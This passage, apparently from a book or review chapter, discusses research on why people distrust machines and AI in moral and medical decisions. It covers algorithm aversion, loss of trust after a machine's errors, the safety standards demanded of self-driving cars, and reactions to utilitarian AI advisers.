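Bigman and Gray's study tested the theory, because finding no link between ratings of mind and permissibility would have counted against it. However, the study cannot establish that seeing less mind causes the aversion. Bigman and Gray randomly assigned people to read about a machine or a human, so the label caused the differences in both ratings. But they didn't randomly assign how much mind each person saw, so the link between mind and permissibility is only a correlation. People who dislike computers might give them low ratings on every question, which would also produce that correlation.

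Disapproving of a decision-maker might also lead people to see less mind in it. Study 5 provides slight evidence for this. Participants saw more mind in the decision-maker when the missile hit its target than when it killed four children (2.89 against 2.56), although the description of the decision-maker was the same. Some may have taken success as a sign of foresight, but approval of the result may also have led participants to see more mind.

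The results on feeling have another problem. In Study 5, nearly everyone gave CompNet the lowest possible score for experience, so those ratings varied too little to correlate much with other ratings. The estimated link between feeling and permissibility therefore came almost entirely from people rating the colonel, and the analysis assumes that the link would be the same for a machine.

A better test is to vary how much mind the decision-maker seems to have. Bigman and Gray did this with a human decision-maker, Colonel Jones, in an additional experiment with 485 people. They described him as high or low in agency and high or low in experience. People rated his decision as more permissible when he was high in agency (3.27 versus 2.71) and when he was high in experience (3.24 versus 2.76). This is good evidence that people want human decision-makers who can think and feel, but weaker evidence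 about machines, because a colonel without feelings may seem cold or even dangerous, whereas people expect a computer to have no feelings.

In Study 8, they tried the same with a machine. Participants listened to a recording of HealthComp, which either spoke in a flat computer voice and said it had no emotions, or spoke expressively and said it had them. The expressive version raised ratings of experience from 1.14 to 1.95, but permissibility rose only from 2.29 to 2.43, which could easily be chance. Bigman and Gray suspect that a machine with feelings unnerved people, cancelling out the benefit. That is possible, but the manipulation was also weak. Even the expressive HealthComp scored far below the human doctors in the other studies (about 4), so most participants probably didn't believe it felt anything.

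The relative importance of agency (thinking) and experience (feeling) also varied. Agency accounted for more of the gap in the parole study, and in the successful surgery, experience didn't account for a statistically significant part of it. In the drone studies, experience accounted for more. This affects how to interpret the aversion, because the agency questions were about whether the decision-maker could plan, communicate and, in the parole study, think things through. Someone who rates a computer low on these may just doubt that it would decide well.

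### Advice and expertise

In Study 7, one of two other studies that tested ways to make a machine more acceptable, 100 people chose who should decide about Jason's operation. Four chose HealthComp, 32 chose Dr Jones alone, and 64 chose Dr Jones after a recommendation from HealthComp. Most people were therefore willing to let a machine contribute to a moral decision as long as a doctor made it.

Study 9 gave participants success rates, meaning the share of decisions with positive outcomes. In one version, 201 people chose between Dr Jones and HealthComp. When both had a success rate of 75%, only 7% chose HealthComp. When HealthComp's rate was 95% and the doctor's was still 75%, 72% chose HealthComp.

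In the other version, each person read about either Dr Jones or HealthComp, with a success rate of 75% or 95%, and rated how permissible it was for that one to decide. Dr Jones averaged 2.94 and HealthComp 2.49, and the success rate made no significant difference. HealthComp with a 95% success rate scored slightly lower than Dr Jones with a 75% rate, but this difference fell just short of statistical significance.

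Without a direct comparison, a higher success rate didn't significantly help either the machine or the doctor. Participants seem to have made little use of the figure for either one, even though all of them had read that doctors succeed 75% of the time on average. A success rate is hard to judge alone, and the choice version showed two side by side. That version is also closer to the decision a hospital would face when considering whether to replace one decision-maker with the other.

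### The belief that machines ignore what is unique

Patients can accept that a machine has an excellent record and still expect it to fail in their own case. In a series of experiments on medical AI published in 2019, Longoni, Bonezzi and Morewedge called this concern uniqueness neglect, the belief that a machine is less able than a human to consider a person's individual characteristics and circumstances. *AI Can Outperform Doctors. So Why Don't Patients Trust It?*, a summary for doctors from the American Association for Physician Leadership, describes reluctance across procedures from skin-cancer screening to pacemaker surgery. People were less likely to use care from an AI and wanted to pay less for it.

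The experiments also changed the belief instead of only measuring it. The reluctance disappeared when the researchers described the AI's care as personalised, when the patient was someone else, and when the AI only supported a doctor's decision. This is stronger causal evidence than a mediation analysis alone, although describing care as personalised may also make it sound better in other ways.

People worried about uniqueness for themselves but not for others, which suggests a bias. Other patients are unique too, and a success rate already includes patients with unusual bodies and histories. A person has no reason to think the rate applies to everyone but her unless she knows of a specific fact that the machine would miss.

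Some machines, however, do ignore what is unique about a person. Calvin Alexander would have been right to complain that TIGER, Louisiana's risk score, took little account of what he had done in prison. A kidney-matching program with no information about a patient's family has the same limitation. Whether concern about uniqueness neglect is mistaken depends on what information the machine has and whether a human in its place would use more.

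Researchers have disagreed about how strong the reluctance is. In *Patients prefer artificial intelligence to a human provider*, Pezzo and Beckstead (2020) reanalysed the data and found that people preferred the human only when the two had performed equally well in the past, and clearly preferred the AI when they knew it was better. In *Resistance to medical artificial intelligence is an attribute*, Longoni and Bonezzi (2020) replied that they had never said people always reject medical AI. In their view, people weigh the fact that a provider is a machine against other considerations, such as cost and performance. That is hard to reconcile with the summary for doctors, which describes patients as reluctant to use medical AI "even when it outperforms human doctors". The original experiments do support the weaker claim that people gave less weight to differences in performance when the provider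 was automated.

Cadario, Longoni and Morewedge reported in *Understanding, explaining, and utilizing medical artificial intelligence* (2021) that people resist medical AI partly because they find algorithms hard to understand and partly because they overestimate how well they understand human medical decisions. A patient may call an algorithm a black box without noticing that she couldn't explain how her dermatologist recognises a harmless mole. This weakens transparency as a reason to prefer a human doctor, though she can at least ask the dermatologist for reasons.

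### Two meta-analyses

The studies by Bigman and Gray used a few vivid life-or-death cases. Two meta-analyses, which pool the results of many experiments, show how typical Bigman and Gray's findings are.

*AI aversion or appreciation?* (2025) combined 442 results from 163 studies, including Bigman and Gray's, with 82,078 participants in total. It tested whether people prefer AI when it seems more capable than humans and personal treatment seems unnecessary. People preferred AI when both conditions held (d = 0.27) and humans otherwise (d = −0.50). According to MIT Sloan, people tend to prefer AI for tasks such as predicting a product's sales or estimating the period of a painting.

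According to the supplement to *AI Aversion or Appreciation?*, people preferred humans about as strongly when one condition was unmet as when both were. A machine's capability therefore did little to reduce that preference if people thought the task required individual attention. This agrees with the work on uniqueness neglect and may help explain the parole results, since a parole board is supposed to consider a prisoner's remorse and rehabilitation as well as his statistical risk.

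Another result in the same supplement raises doubts about the idea that lack of feeling is the main problem. Thirteen coders rated how much each decision involved emotions and how much it involved logical reasoning. When the researchers used these ratings in place of capability, personalisation or both, they could no longer predict when people would prefer AI. This doesn't refute Bigman and Gray, because how emotional a task is differs from how much feeling people see in a machine. But it suggests that people don't generally reserve emotional tasks for humans.

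The two conditions are a rough guide, because even where both held, the researchers estimated that the true effect in a new study could plausibly range from slight aversion to strong appreciation. Coders, not the original participants, rated how capable AI seemed and how much personal treatment each task needed, so the meta-analysis can't show whether participants were right about the machines they rejected. It also includes no articles from after 2022, so it provides little evidence about reactions to modern chatbots.

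*From Tools to Agents* (Li, Lai and Wang, 2025) pooled 287 results from 136 studies with more than 119,000 participants and found a much smaller average reluctance (d = −0.15). If ratings followed bell curves, a random person rating an AI would give a higher score than a random person rating a human about 46% of the time, compared with 50% if there were no reluctance. The two figures are compatible because −0.50 excludes the situations in which people tend to prefer AI, whereas −0.15 is an average over all situations.

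Their statistical model separates several features that Bigman and Gray's cases had combined. Holding the other features constant, acceptance was 0.20 lower for tasks involving moral judgement, 0.34 lower when the AI acted by itself instead of advising, and 0.48 higher when the AI seemed more capable than humans. If these effects add up, acceptance would be about 0.54 lower for an AI that makes a moral decision by itself than for one that gives advice on a non-moral matter, and seeming more capable than humans would offset most of that difference. The estimate for moral tasks provides the comparison with non-moral decisions that Bigman and Gray lacked, though it covers quite different tasks, including hiring and court decisions.

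Li and colleagues also found that people were less willing to accept AI with humanlike looks or language, which fits the failure of HealthComp's expressive voice. Only 18 of the results involved such AI, so this finding is less certain than the effect of giving the AI an advisory role.

Acceptance rose by about 0.02 for each later year of publication. At that rate, general acceptance would take about ten years to rise by as much as the penalty for moral tasks. But the trend covers all tasks, so the penalty itself could be shrinking, growing or staying the same. Acceptance may have risen because people became more familiar with AI, because AI improved, or because researchers changed which systems they study.

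### When the aversion is a bias

*An Anatomy of Algorithm Aversion* (Sunstein and Gaffe, 2024) says that preferring a human to an algorithm appears to be a serious mistake when the algorithm performs better and seems reasonable when the human does. When nobody knows which performs better, the preference may or may not be a mistake. The causes of aversion it lists include moral qualms, a desire for control, ignorance of why algorithms perform well, and harsher reactions to a machine's errors than to a person's. Only some of these involve a false belief about performance.

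In Bigman and Gray's first six studies, participants learned the outcome of at most one case, which isn't enough to show that their aversion to machines making moral decisions was a bias. In 2018, it wasn't irrational to expect a supercomputer to misjudge a prisoner's remorse.

The choice version of Study 9 better separates the expectation that a machine will perform badly from other objections to it. When the success rates were equal, 93% chose the doctor over the computer. If participants believed those rates, a mistaken expectation that the computer would do worse can't explain their choice. They may have wanted someone who could answer to Jason's parents, thought that a doctor had the standing to decide for a child and a computer didn't, or just felt more comfortable with a person. Whatever the reason, the preference didn't worsen expected outcomes, so by the reliance rule it wasn't a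 mistake.

When HealthComp was better, 28% still chose the doctor, which meant accepting 20 more bad outcomes in every 100 decisions. Some may not have believed the figures, or may have thought that Jason was an exception whom the machine would misjudge. That would be a mistaken prediction, since nothing in the story supported it. Others may have thought that having an accountable human decide was worth the extra bad outcomes. This view is coherent despite the harm it accepts, but it's impossible to tell from Bigman and Gray's data how many people held it.

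None of Bigman and Gray's studies varied who would answer for the decision, so accountability remains a guess about why people prefer humans when performance is equal. In Study 7, 96 of 100 participants wanted a doctor to make the final decision, which could reflect a concern for accountability. But they may also have expected a doctor with a machine's advice to decide better than either would alone. That expectation can be wrong, as in the worked example in the previous section.

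In the experiments on uniqueness neglect, participants' reluctance seems more clearly to have come from a prediction about how well the machine would treat them. It disappeared when the AI's care was described as personalised, even though that description gave the AI no legal authority and made nobody answerable for its mistakes. A hospital could address this worry with evidence about how the system performs for similar patients, if the evidence is good.

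Someone who thinks that only a being with feelings may make a moral decision would reject a machine whatever its success rate. Few of the participants in Study 9 seem to have held that view strictly. The share who chose HealthComp was 7% when its success rate equalled the doctor's and 72% when it produced 20 more good outcomes in every 100 decisions. Bigman and Gray assigned participants to these conditions at random, so about 65 in every 100 would presumably have switched from the doctor to the machine because of its higher success rate. These people may have valued a human mind, but they valued the additional good outcomes more.

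## Losing trust after a machine's error, and asking more of machines than of people

Real systems seldom come with a clear success rate like the one Bigman and Gray gave HealthComp, their fictional surgical computer. People more often judge a machine by the mistakes they see or hear about. Sunstein and Gaffe call the tendency to judge a machine's mistakes more harshly than a person's "asymmetrical forgiveness."

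### Betting against a better forecaster

In *Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2015) reported five experiments on this tendency. In the first, 361 people at a Wharton School laboratory acted as business school admissions officers. They read eight facts about each real former applicant, such as test scores and work experience, and predicted how successful the applicant had been, as a percentile among classmates. A statistical model also made predictions from the same facts.

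The researchers randomly assigned participants to four groups. One made 15 practice forecasts and learned the right answers, one saw the model's forecasts with the right answers, one did both, and one had no practice. Everyone then chose whether to be paid for their own forecasts or the model's on ten new applicants, earning $1 for each forecast within five percentiles of the right answer.

Participants who had seen the model's forecasts were less likely to bet on it than those who had not, even though it would have earned them more on average ($1.78) than their own forecasts ($1.38). Across the five experiments, 83% of the people who saw both the model's practice forecasts and their own saw the model do better. Even these people were less likely to choose the model than people who had never seen it work, and the difference was statistically significant in three of the four experiments that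 tested it.

The effect also appeared when participants chose between the model's forecasts and a stranger's. It appeared again in a task of estimating how many airline passengers departed from each American state, where the model's errors were about half the size of people's. Dietvorst and colleagues repeated the airline experiment with 1,036 people because some similar earlier studies had given weaker results, and the effect held. *Algorithmic Transference* (Longoni, Cian and Kyung, 2023) cites similar results from other teams. One exception was an algorithm that could learn.

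These tasks did not involve moral decisions. A bad forecast cost the participant some money and harmed nobody else, so the experiments show how people react to a machine's errors in general, but not how they react when a machine treats someone unjustly.

Seeing the model's errors also appears to have made participants' beliefs about it more accurate. People who hadn't seen its admissions forecasts guessed that about 47% of them would fall within five percentiles of the truth. Those who had seen them guessed 28% or 37%, depending on whether they had also made forecasts themselves. The payments imply that the true figure was about 18%. Participants made a larger mistake about their own forecasts. Even after practice, they thought roughly 30% would be that close, when the true figure was about 14%.

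In the larger airline experiment, people became too pessimistic about the model. Those with no practice guessed that its forecasts would be off by an average of 5.1 places in a ranking of the 50 states. Those who had seen both the model's forecasts and their own guessed 6.5. The true figure was about 4.4. They still expected their own forecasts to be worse, off by 8.3 places on average. A low opinion of the model therefore can't fully explain why people bet against it. Across the experiments, most participants who were equally confident in the model and the human chose the human.

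They may have hoped that the human would improve. In seven studies, Reich, Kaju and Maglio (2022) found that people tend to avoid algorithmic advice because they assume that algorithms, unlike humans, can't learn from mistakes. In Dietvorst and colleagues' second experiment, participants rated themselves much better than the model at learning from mistakes, but their average error barely changed, from 29.1 percentiles in practice to 28.6 in the paid forecasts. They may also have wanted control. In *Overcoming Algorithm Aversion*, Dietvorst, Simmons and Massey (2020) found that people use an imperfect algorithm more readily if they can adjust its forecasts even slightly.

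### How much one error should matter

Suppose a hospital installs a program that decides which patients to treat first. A nurse thinks there is an 80% chance that the program is good, meaning it is wrong in 10% of cases, and a 20% chance that it is poor, meaning it is wrong in 30%. The doctor who used to decide was wrong in 25% of cases. All mistakes are equally bad.

The nurse then sees the program make a mistake. A poor program is three times as likely as a good one to make a mistake, so by Bayes' rule, the standard formula for updating a belief on new evidence, the odds that the program is good fall from 4:1 to 4:3. The table shows what she should believe after this and other observations.

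| What the nurse has seen | Chance that the program is good | Chance that its next decision is wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing yet | 80% | 14% |
| One mistake | 57% | 19% |
| Two mistakes in a row | 31% | 24% |
| Three mistakes in a row | 13% | 27% |
| One mistake in ten decisions | 93% | 11% |

One mistake should lower her trust considerably, but she should still prefer the program to the doctor. She would have to see three mistakes in a row before the doctor became the better choice. If she has seen only one wrong decision out of ten, she should trust the program more than she did at the start. She would be overreacting if she gave up on the program after one mistake, or remembered the mistake and forgot the nine good decisions.

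The same arithmetic applies to a new doctor she is equally unsure about, but not to one she has worked with for 20 years, because one more mistake adds little to what she knows about him. This may partly explain Dietvorst and colleagues' results. Participants had a lifetime's experience of their own judgement, and seeing their own errors didn't significantly reduce their confidence in it. When the human forecaster was a stranger, seeing the errors did reduce confidence, but only by about 0.2 points on a five-point scale, compared with about 0.4 for the model. Unfamiliarity probably isn't the whole explanation, because the stranger's errors were larger than the model's but reduced confidence less.

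People who start with unrealistic expectations should also lose a lot of trust. In the larger airline experiment, participants with no practice expected the model to get the exact rank of about 30 of the 50 states, but it could get only six right. If someone believes that computers don't make mistakes, the bias is in that belief, not in her loss of trust after seeing a mistake.

### From one failed system to another

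Losing trust in a program that has failed is different from losing trust in other programs because of that failure. Longoni and colleagues studied the loss of trust in other programs in 13 experiments with 3,724 participants, mostly about public benefits. Unlike the forecasting tasks, these cases involve moral decisions, because an official or a program that wrongly cuts a disabled person's support harms her and denies her what she is owed.

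One experiment used the true story of Tammy Dobbs, an Arkansas woman with cerebral palsy. The state had given her 56 hours of home care a week, and in 2016 an algorithm cut this to 32 without explanation. Half the participants read that an algorithm had made the cut, and half read that a person had. They then rated how likely another algorithm, or another person, was to make wrong calculations for the state of Kentucky. The average rating on a seven-point scale was 5.32 for the algorithm and 4.84 for the person. The gap was similar in a sample of people who worked or had trained in technology.

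Participants may have expected algorithms to be worse at this work regardless of what had happened in Arkansas. To reduce this problem, Longoni and colleagues told participants in later experiments that 35 to 40% of benefit calculations were inaccurate on average, but the gap remained. Participants also thought that algorithms doing this work were more alike than people doing it, and this belief statistically accounted for most of the gap.

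A further experiment changed this belief directly by telling some participants that different contractors had trained the states' algorithms, which therefore had little in common. These participants rated the second algorithm 4.64 on average, compared with 5.28 among those who weren't told this, and their rating no longer differed significantly from the rating for a person. The gap between the ratings for the algorithm and the person also disappeared when the second algorithm only assisted a human who made the final decision.

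These results suggest that the reaction comes less from prejudice against machines than from a false assumption, which people drop when corrected. The assumption can still cost families money. In a sample of people who were pregnant or had children under 18, those who had read about an algorithm's failure said they would be less likely to apply for family benefits if their own state used an algorithm. A family that needs the money would usually do better to apply and appeal any mistake.

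### When one failure is good evidence of others

One defense of the sharper reaction is that a machine's errors may be correlated. Suppose a thousand offices use a benefits program that miscalculates the income of anyone with two part-time jobs, and 2% of claimants have two such jobs. The program will wrong all of these claimants, in every office, until someone fixes it. Now suppose that a thousand caseworkers each get 2% of claims wrong for unrelated reasons, such as tiredness or a misread form. The total number of errors is the same, but a claimant wronged by one caseworker would probably get the right answer from another.

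When one program handles many cases, a failure in one can reveal more about the next than one person's mistake reveals about a colleague's work. Longoni and colleagues mention an automated system in Michigan that wrongly charged tens of thousands of residents with fraud. Anyone who learned why the first few charges were wrong would have had good reason to doubt the rest.

A machine's error justifies a sharper loss of trust when the next decision comes from the same program or a close copy, concerns a similar case, and comes before anyone has fixed the fault. It justifies much less when the error came from a mistyped form, or when the next case lacks the feature that caused the trouble. One repair can also fix every copy at once, whereas a manager has to retrain a thousand caseworkers. People's errors can be correlated too, as when caseworkers all follow the same faulty manual and wrong the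 same kinds of claimants.

The argument only partly justifies participants who transferred a failure from one state's algorithm to another's. Longoni and colleagues think it unlikely that government systems resemble each other, because agencies either build their own or hire various contractors, but participants who weren't told this couldn't rule out a shared supplier. Assuming that the systems are similar would also be more reasonable if many agencies built them on the same language model. Even then, a bad moral judgement might not recur, since these models can change their answers when someone rewords the question.

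Correlated errors also don't justify betting against the model in Dietvorst and colleagues' study. Participants had seen up to 15 of its forecasts, and their pay depended on average accuracy over the next ten. Whether the model's errors had a common cause didn't affect which forecaster would earn them more on average.

### The safety people demand from self-driving cars

People may also set a higher standard for a machine than for a person before the machine has made any mistake. Bonnefon and colleagues describe a representative survey in Germany about predictions of loan defaults and reoffending. Respondents thought human experts got 20 to 30% of these predictions wrong, but wanted machines to get fewer than 10% wrong. A machine that was wrong in 15% of cases would therefore fall short of their standard, even though it made fewer mistakes than they thought experts did.

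Holding self-driving cars to such a standard can lead to more deaths. *How safe is safe enough?* (Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan, 2021) cites an estimate by the RAND Corporation, an American research institute, that allowing the cars on the road once they are 10% safer than the average driver would save hundreds of thousands more lives over 30 years than waiting until they are nearly perfect. This is partly because cars on the road collect data that helps improve them.

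In their first survey, Shariff and colleagues analysed answers from 1,745 Americans. Half said how much safer than the average driver a self-driving car would have to be before they would ride in one. The others answered the same question about a human Uber or Lyft driver. Everyone also estimated what share of accidents would disappear if all Americans drove the way they themselves did. Only 11% would ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver.

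Participants' opinion of their own driving explained much of this. The median participant thought that 66% of accidents would disappear if everyone drove as they did. People who thought they drove more safely than a given car were much less likely to accept it, and this predicted their answers better than age or gender did. Whether the driver was a machine had a less consistent effect. People were more willing to ride with a human driver than in an equally safe self-driving car when both were 75% or 90% safer than average, but not when both were 10% safer.

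The 66% figure doesn't prove that most participants were wrong about themselves. If two in ten drivers cause eight in ten accidents, the other eight drivers are 75% safer than the average. The scale also gave people no way to say they drove worse than average. Shariff and colleagues therefore ran a second survey, which asked people what percentage of drivers they drove more safely than. According to Bonnefon and colleagues, the median respondent claimed to be in the top 25%. Half of all drivers can't be in the top quarter, so many of these people must have overestimated themselves.

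A driver who is safer than the car has a good reason not to switch, but one who wrongly believes this will choose the more dangerous option, just as participants chose the worse option when they bet on their own admissions forecasts. The mistake is hard to correct because few drivers have enough accidents to learn how safe they are. Shariff and colleagues tried to correct it in a third study and concluded that the biases behind these demands are "stubbornly hard to overcome".

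Correlated errors matter more to a regulator than to a passenger. A passenger who knew a car's true accident rate wouldn't need to consider accidents with a common cause separately, because the rate already includes them. But a regulator has to estimate the rate from past driving, which may not reveal a rare software fault that could affect thousands of cars on the same day. She has good reason to demand a margin of safety, though not perfection, until she has more evidence.

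### Whether chatbots have changed the reaction

All of these experiments predate ChatGPT's release in late 2022. Regular chatbot users have since seen many mistakes alongside many good answers, so one more mistake should surprise them less, just as the nurse learns little from another mistake by a doctor she has known for years. Acceptance of AI has risen slowly in the studies that Li and colleagues pooled in 2025, but their analysis covers acceptance in general, and people can use a system more while still overreacting to its errors.

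Some evidence suggests that people do overreact to an AI's errors. Marginal Revolution's *How badly do humans misjudge AIs?* (2024) quotes the abstract of a study in which people assumed that whatever is hard for humans is also hard for AI, so they concluded too much from an AI's failures at tasks humans find easy and its successes at tasks humans find hard. A person who can't do simple sums is probably bad at algebra, but an AI that fails an easy task may still be good at harder ones. In a field experiment, users judged an AI that gave parenting advice partly by how closely its answers resembled what a human might say, even when the answers were equally uninformative. If people judge moral advice in the same way, an odd remark could reduce their trust in an AI more than a plausible answer that is just as unhelpful.

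## Distrusting an AI because of the moral view it expresses

People can lose trust in an adviser because of the moral view he expresses, even if he has made no mistake. If he says it is right to push a stranger off a footbridge to save five others, utilitarians will agree, but many listeners will wonder what else he would be willing to do. Psychologists have studied this reaction to human advisers for about a decade, and to machines more recently.

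### What a verdict suggests about a person

In *Inference of Trustworthiness from Intuitive Moral Judgments* (2016), Everett, Pizarro and Crockett told participants how other people had judged the footbridge case, in which pushing a man to his death would save five others. Some had endorsed the push because it is better to save five lives than one. Others had rejected it because killing is wrong even when it has good consequences. Participants rated those who rejected the push as more trustworthy and trusted them more in a trust game. Several other research groups have found the same.

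One proposed reason people trust deontologists more is that they seem more committed to other people. Someone who refuses to kill a stranger to save five seems unlikely to betray a friend just because doing so would help more people. This would explain why participants distrusted utilitarians less when the utilitarians said the decision had been very hard to make. Deontologists may also seem more predictable, because it is easier to know what someone will do if they always keep their promises than if they work out each time whether keeping one would do the most good.

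Myers and Everett explain that the evidence on predictability is mixed. In the 2016 research, participants put more trust in a person who respected others' wishes, even if that meant breaking a moral rule, than in one who kept the rules even when this did harm. But in a 2021 study by Turpin and colleagues, utilitarians no longer seemed less moral than deontologists once the researchers had made the utilitarians seem more predictable.

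A simpler explanation is that people trust those who agree with them, and most people oppose pushing someone to their death to save others. *Deontologists are not always trusted over utilitarians* (Bostyn, Chandrashekar and Roets, 2023) tested this with 930 North Americans, using a case in which most people favour the sacrifice. Gas is leaking into a hospital room full of patients, and a doctor can divert it into a room with one soldier. Participants saw a partner's verdict and decided how many of 10 credits to entrust to them. Those who favoured diverting the gas gave utilitarian partners about 2.7 more credits than deontological ones, while those who opposed it gave utilitarians about 1.5 fewer. Since the first group was larger, participants trusted utilitarians more on average.

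People may also misjudge someone's character from their moral verdict. Capraro, Sippel and colleagues (2018), in *People making deontological judgments in the Trapdoor dilemma*, used a version of the footbridge case in which a switch drops the large stranger through a trapdoor. Participants were more willing to trust deontologists, who refused the sacrifice, with their money than utilitarians, who accepted it, but deontologists returned 33% of what they received and utilitarians 34%. Participants also expected deontologists to give a stranger 30% of a small sum and utilitarians 24%, but deontologists gave 22% and utilitarians 24%. Only 72 people were in the role of returning money, so the study could have missed a modest difference, but it gives no reason to think that people who refuse the sacrifice are more honest or more generous towards strangers.

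### The same advice from a person and from an AI

Myers and Everett examined how these inferences apply to AI moral advisers. They ran four studies with 2,604 participants in the United Kingdom and preregistered them, recording their plans before collecting data.

The 1,008 participants in Study 1 read about either two human advisers or two AI advisers, each judging a different dilemma. In one dilemma, killing was the means of saving others. For example, a man hiding from enemy soldiers could smother his crying baby to keep the soldiers from finding the group. In the other, the death was a side effect, as when someone redirects poisonous gas from a room with several people into a room with one. One adviser recommended the sacrifice for the greater good, and the other rejected it because killing is wrong. The human and AI advisers gave these reasons in the same words. Participants said what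 they thought should happen before they saw the advice.

Study 2 had 1,030 participants and replaced the side-effect cases with dilemmas about helping. In one dilemma, a man could either give his savings to a charity that would save many children from malaria or help buy a guide dog for a child at his son's school.

Participants trusted the AI advisers less than human advisers who gave the same advice. The published test statistics imply a gap of about 0.4 standard deviations in both studies. Participants were also less willing to trust an AI adviser on other issues (by about 0.5 standard deviations) and slightly more inclined to blame someone who followed its advice (by about 0.2). The gap in trust is about a quarter the size of the one Bigman and Gray found in their driving study. This fits the other evidence that people object less to a machine that only advises, although the two teams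 asked different questions in different countries.

The effect of the advice itself depended on what participants thought of the dilemma:

| Type of dilemma | Participants who favoured the utilitarian option | Trust in utilitarian advisers compared with deontological ones | The same comparison, allowing for agreement |
|---|---|---|---|
| Death as a side effect (Study 1) | 70% | Higher | Slightly lower |
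| Killing as a means (Study 1) | 42% | Lower | Slightly lower |
| Killing as a means (Study 2) | 45% | Lower | Slightly lower |
| Helping strangers or those close by (Study 2) | 22% | Lower | No significant difference |

In Study 2, people trusted utilitarian advisers about 0.4 standard deviations less than deontological ones, in large part because they disagreed with the advice. When Myers and Everett controlled for how much each participant agreed, the gap disappeared in the dilemmas about helping and shrank to about 0.1 in the dilemmas about killing. This is close to what Bostyn and colleagues found, although in Myers and Everett's study people slightly distrusted advisers who endorsed killing even when they agreed with them.

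In the studies' main analyses, the loss of trust from giving utilitarian advice didn't differ significantly between human and AI advisers. After allowing for agreement with the advice, Study 2 found a larger loss for humans in the dilemmas about killing. An AI that recommends a sacrifice starts with less trust than a human, and loses about as much as a human would for the same advice, or somewhat less. The University of Kent's summary of the research, *People are wary of AI giving moral advice*, could give readers the mistaken impression that the studies found a larger loss for AI.

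Even people who agreed with an AI's advice expected to disagree with it more in future than with a human's. Myers and Everett asked participants whether they expected to agree with the adviser again on a different moral problem. The more strongly participants agreed with a human adviser, the more they expected to agree again, but the more strongly they agreed with an AI, the less they expected to, as though they thought the good advice had been a fluke. The difference was small, but it appeared in both studies.

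Part of this reaction could be reasonable. Someone who thinks an AI's verdicts are partly random will learn less when it agrees with her once than when a person does, so she should expect less future agreement from the AI than from the person. But the AI's agreement should still raise her expectation a little. If it lowered her expectation, she made a mistake, though a correlation across participants can't show that any particular person made it.

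### Expecting machines to decide by outcomes

Participants may have discounted the AI's agreement because they expected it to be utilitarian in other cases. In Study 2, deontological advice surprised them more when it came from an AI, and utilitarian advice surprised them more when it came from a human.

Study 3b tested this expectation without labelling the advisers as human or AI. In it, 377 people saw the verdicts of four advisers on a case in which a man must kill a colleague to stop a bomb. One adviser always recommended killing, and another always refused. A third refused when five lives were at stake but recommended killing when 1,000 were. The fourth changed its verdict when the man in the story was replaced by a woman, which should make no difference. After rating how much they trusted each adviser, participants learned that at least one was an AI and guessed which one was most likely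 to be an AI. The adviser who always recommended killing was chosen by 48.5% of participants, compared with the 25% expected from random guessing.

People may expect machines to be utilitarian because of how they link personality to moral judgment. *The Effects of Social Perception on Moral Judgment* found that people expect utilitarian verdicts from someone who seems competent and deontological verdicts from someone who seems warm. The CompNet studies showed that people see almost no capacity for feeling in machines, so machines may seem to lack the warmth that people associate with deontological verdicts.

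People may want machines to be utilitarian, as well as predict that they will be. Bertram Malle, Matthias Scheutz and colleagues found some evidence of this preference in 2015, when their participants believed more strongly that a robot should sacrifice one person for the good of many than that a human should.

How people judge a robot's moral choice may depend on what kind of robot they imagine. *Which Robot Am I Thinking About?* (Malle and Scheutz, 2016) reports experiments in which a repairman, a robot or an AI could save four miners in a runaway train by sacrificing another miner. Participants judged a mechanical-looking robot more harshly for letting the four die than for sacrificing the one, but they judged a human more harshly for sacrificing the one. They judged a robot pictured as more humanlike much as they judged the human, although the written description was the same, and they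 also judged the AI, which had no robot body, like the human. The difference between the mechanical robot and the human disappeared when the text drew attention to the miner who would die. It didn't reappear clearly in a second experiment with 941 people, and a third experiment gave only weak support for it. So appearance may matter, but the effect is small and unreliable.

In *AI in the Sky* (Malle, Thapa Magar and Scheutz, 2017), a human pilot, an autonomous drone or an AI had to decide whether to fire a missile at terrorists planning a suicide bombing, with a child in the blast zone. Participants considered the strike about equally obligatory for all three, at 83% for the pilot and the AI and 80% for the drone, even though they blamed the human and the machines differently for their decisions. People may therefore distrust AI advisers partly because they expect the AI to be more utilitarian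 than they would like.

### Approving of a car that would sacrifice its owner

People believe that self-driving cars should be utilitarian but say they would buy one that protects its passengers over other people, according to Capraro and colleagues' summary of *The Social Dilemma of Autonomous Vehicles* (Bonnefon, Shariff and Rahwan, 2016).

Suppose a car must kill either its one passenger or three pedestrians. A person who doesn't know which of the four she will be has a one in four chance of dying if cars minimise deaths and a three in four chance if they protect passengers, so she has good reason to want every car to minimise deaths. But when she buys a car, she knows she will usually be the passenger, so a car that protects passengers is safer for her.

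She may refuse to buy the utilitarian car because she is certain it will do exactly what its designers promise, so her two answers don't reveal a false belief about the machine. Her refusal separates the two explanations for distrust of utilitarians, because the car is perfectly predictable but not committed to her. Public approval of utilitarian machines is therefore a poor guide to whether people will rely on them.

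By the self-interest check described earlier, her answers would show bias only if she called the protective car morally wiser because it protected her. Wanting to survive is not itself a bias, though more people would die if everyone bought protective cars.

### A chatbot's tone and its verdict

Most of these participants read short descriptions of a machine. In an experiment described in Dolan's *New research reveals how humans judge the moral minds of artificial intelligence* (2026), Lianshan Zhang and Mei Yin Zhao had 447 people in China first talk to a chatbot for about six minutes about stress and ways of coping with it. The chatbot was either warm, expressing care and using emojis, or formal and efficient. Participants then read a dilemma about either life and death or a less serious harm, and the chatbot gave a scripted utilitarian or deontological answer.

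The chatbot's tone alone, whether warm or formal, had little effect on how capable of moral choice or moral feeling it seemed. When the harm was less serious, participants tended to find the warm chatbot more trustworthy. When lives were at stake, they thought the formal one was more capable of both moral choice and moral feeling, particularly if it gave the utilitarian answer.

Participants also saw slightly more moral feeling in the chatbot when it accepted harm to one person to save others, although people usually see deontologists as warmer than utilitarians. Zhang suggests that participants took the utilitarian answer as concern for the people it would save. A chatbot that explains a sacrifice may therefore seem less cold than a person who endorses one in a single sentence. But people can see more feeling in a chatbot without trusting it more, and the experiment had no human adviser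 for comparison.

The findings also need to be replicated. Two tones, two levels of harm and two verdicts make eight combinations, or about 56 people for each if every participant saw only one. That is a small sample for detecting a pattern that depends on all three factors. The participants were mostly young, urban and well educated.

If the pattern holds, it is a reason for caution about how people judge moral advice, because a chatbot's tone in a conversation about stress is weak evidence of whether its later verdict is right. Trust that rises because the tone suits the occasion is unwarranted in Jacovi and colleagues' sense, since the quality of the advice didn't cause it.

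### When a verdict is good evidence

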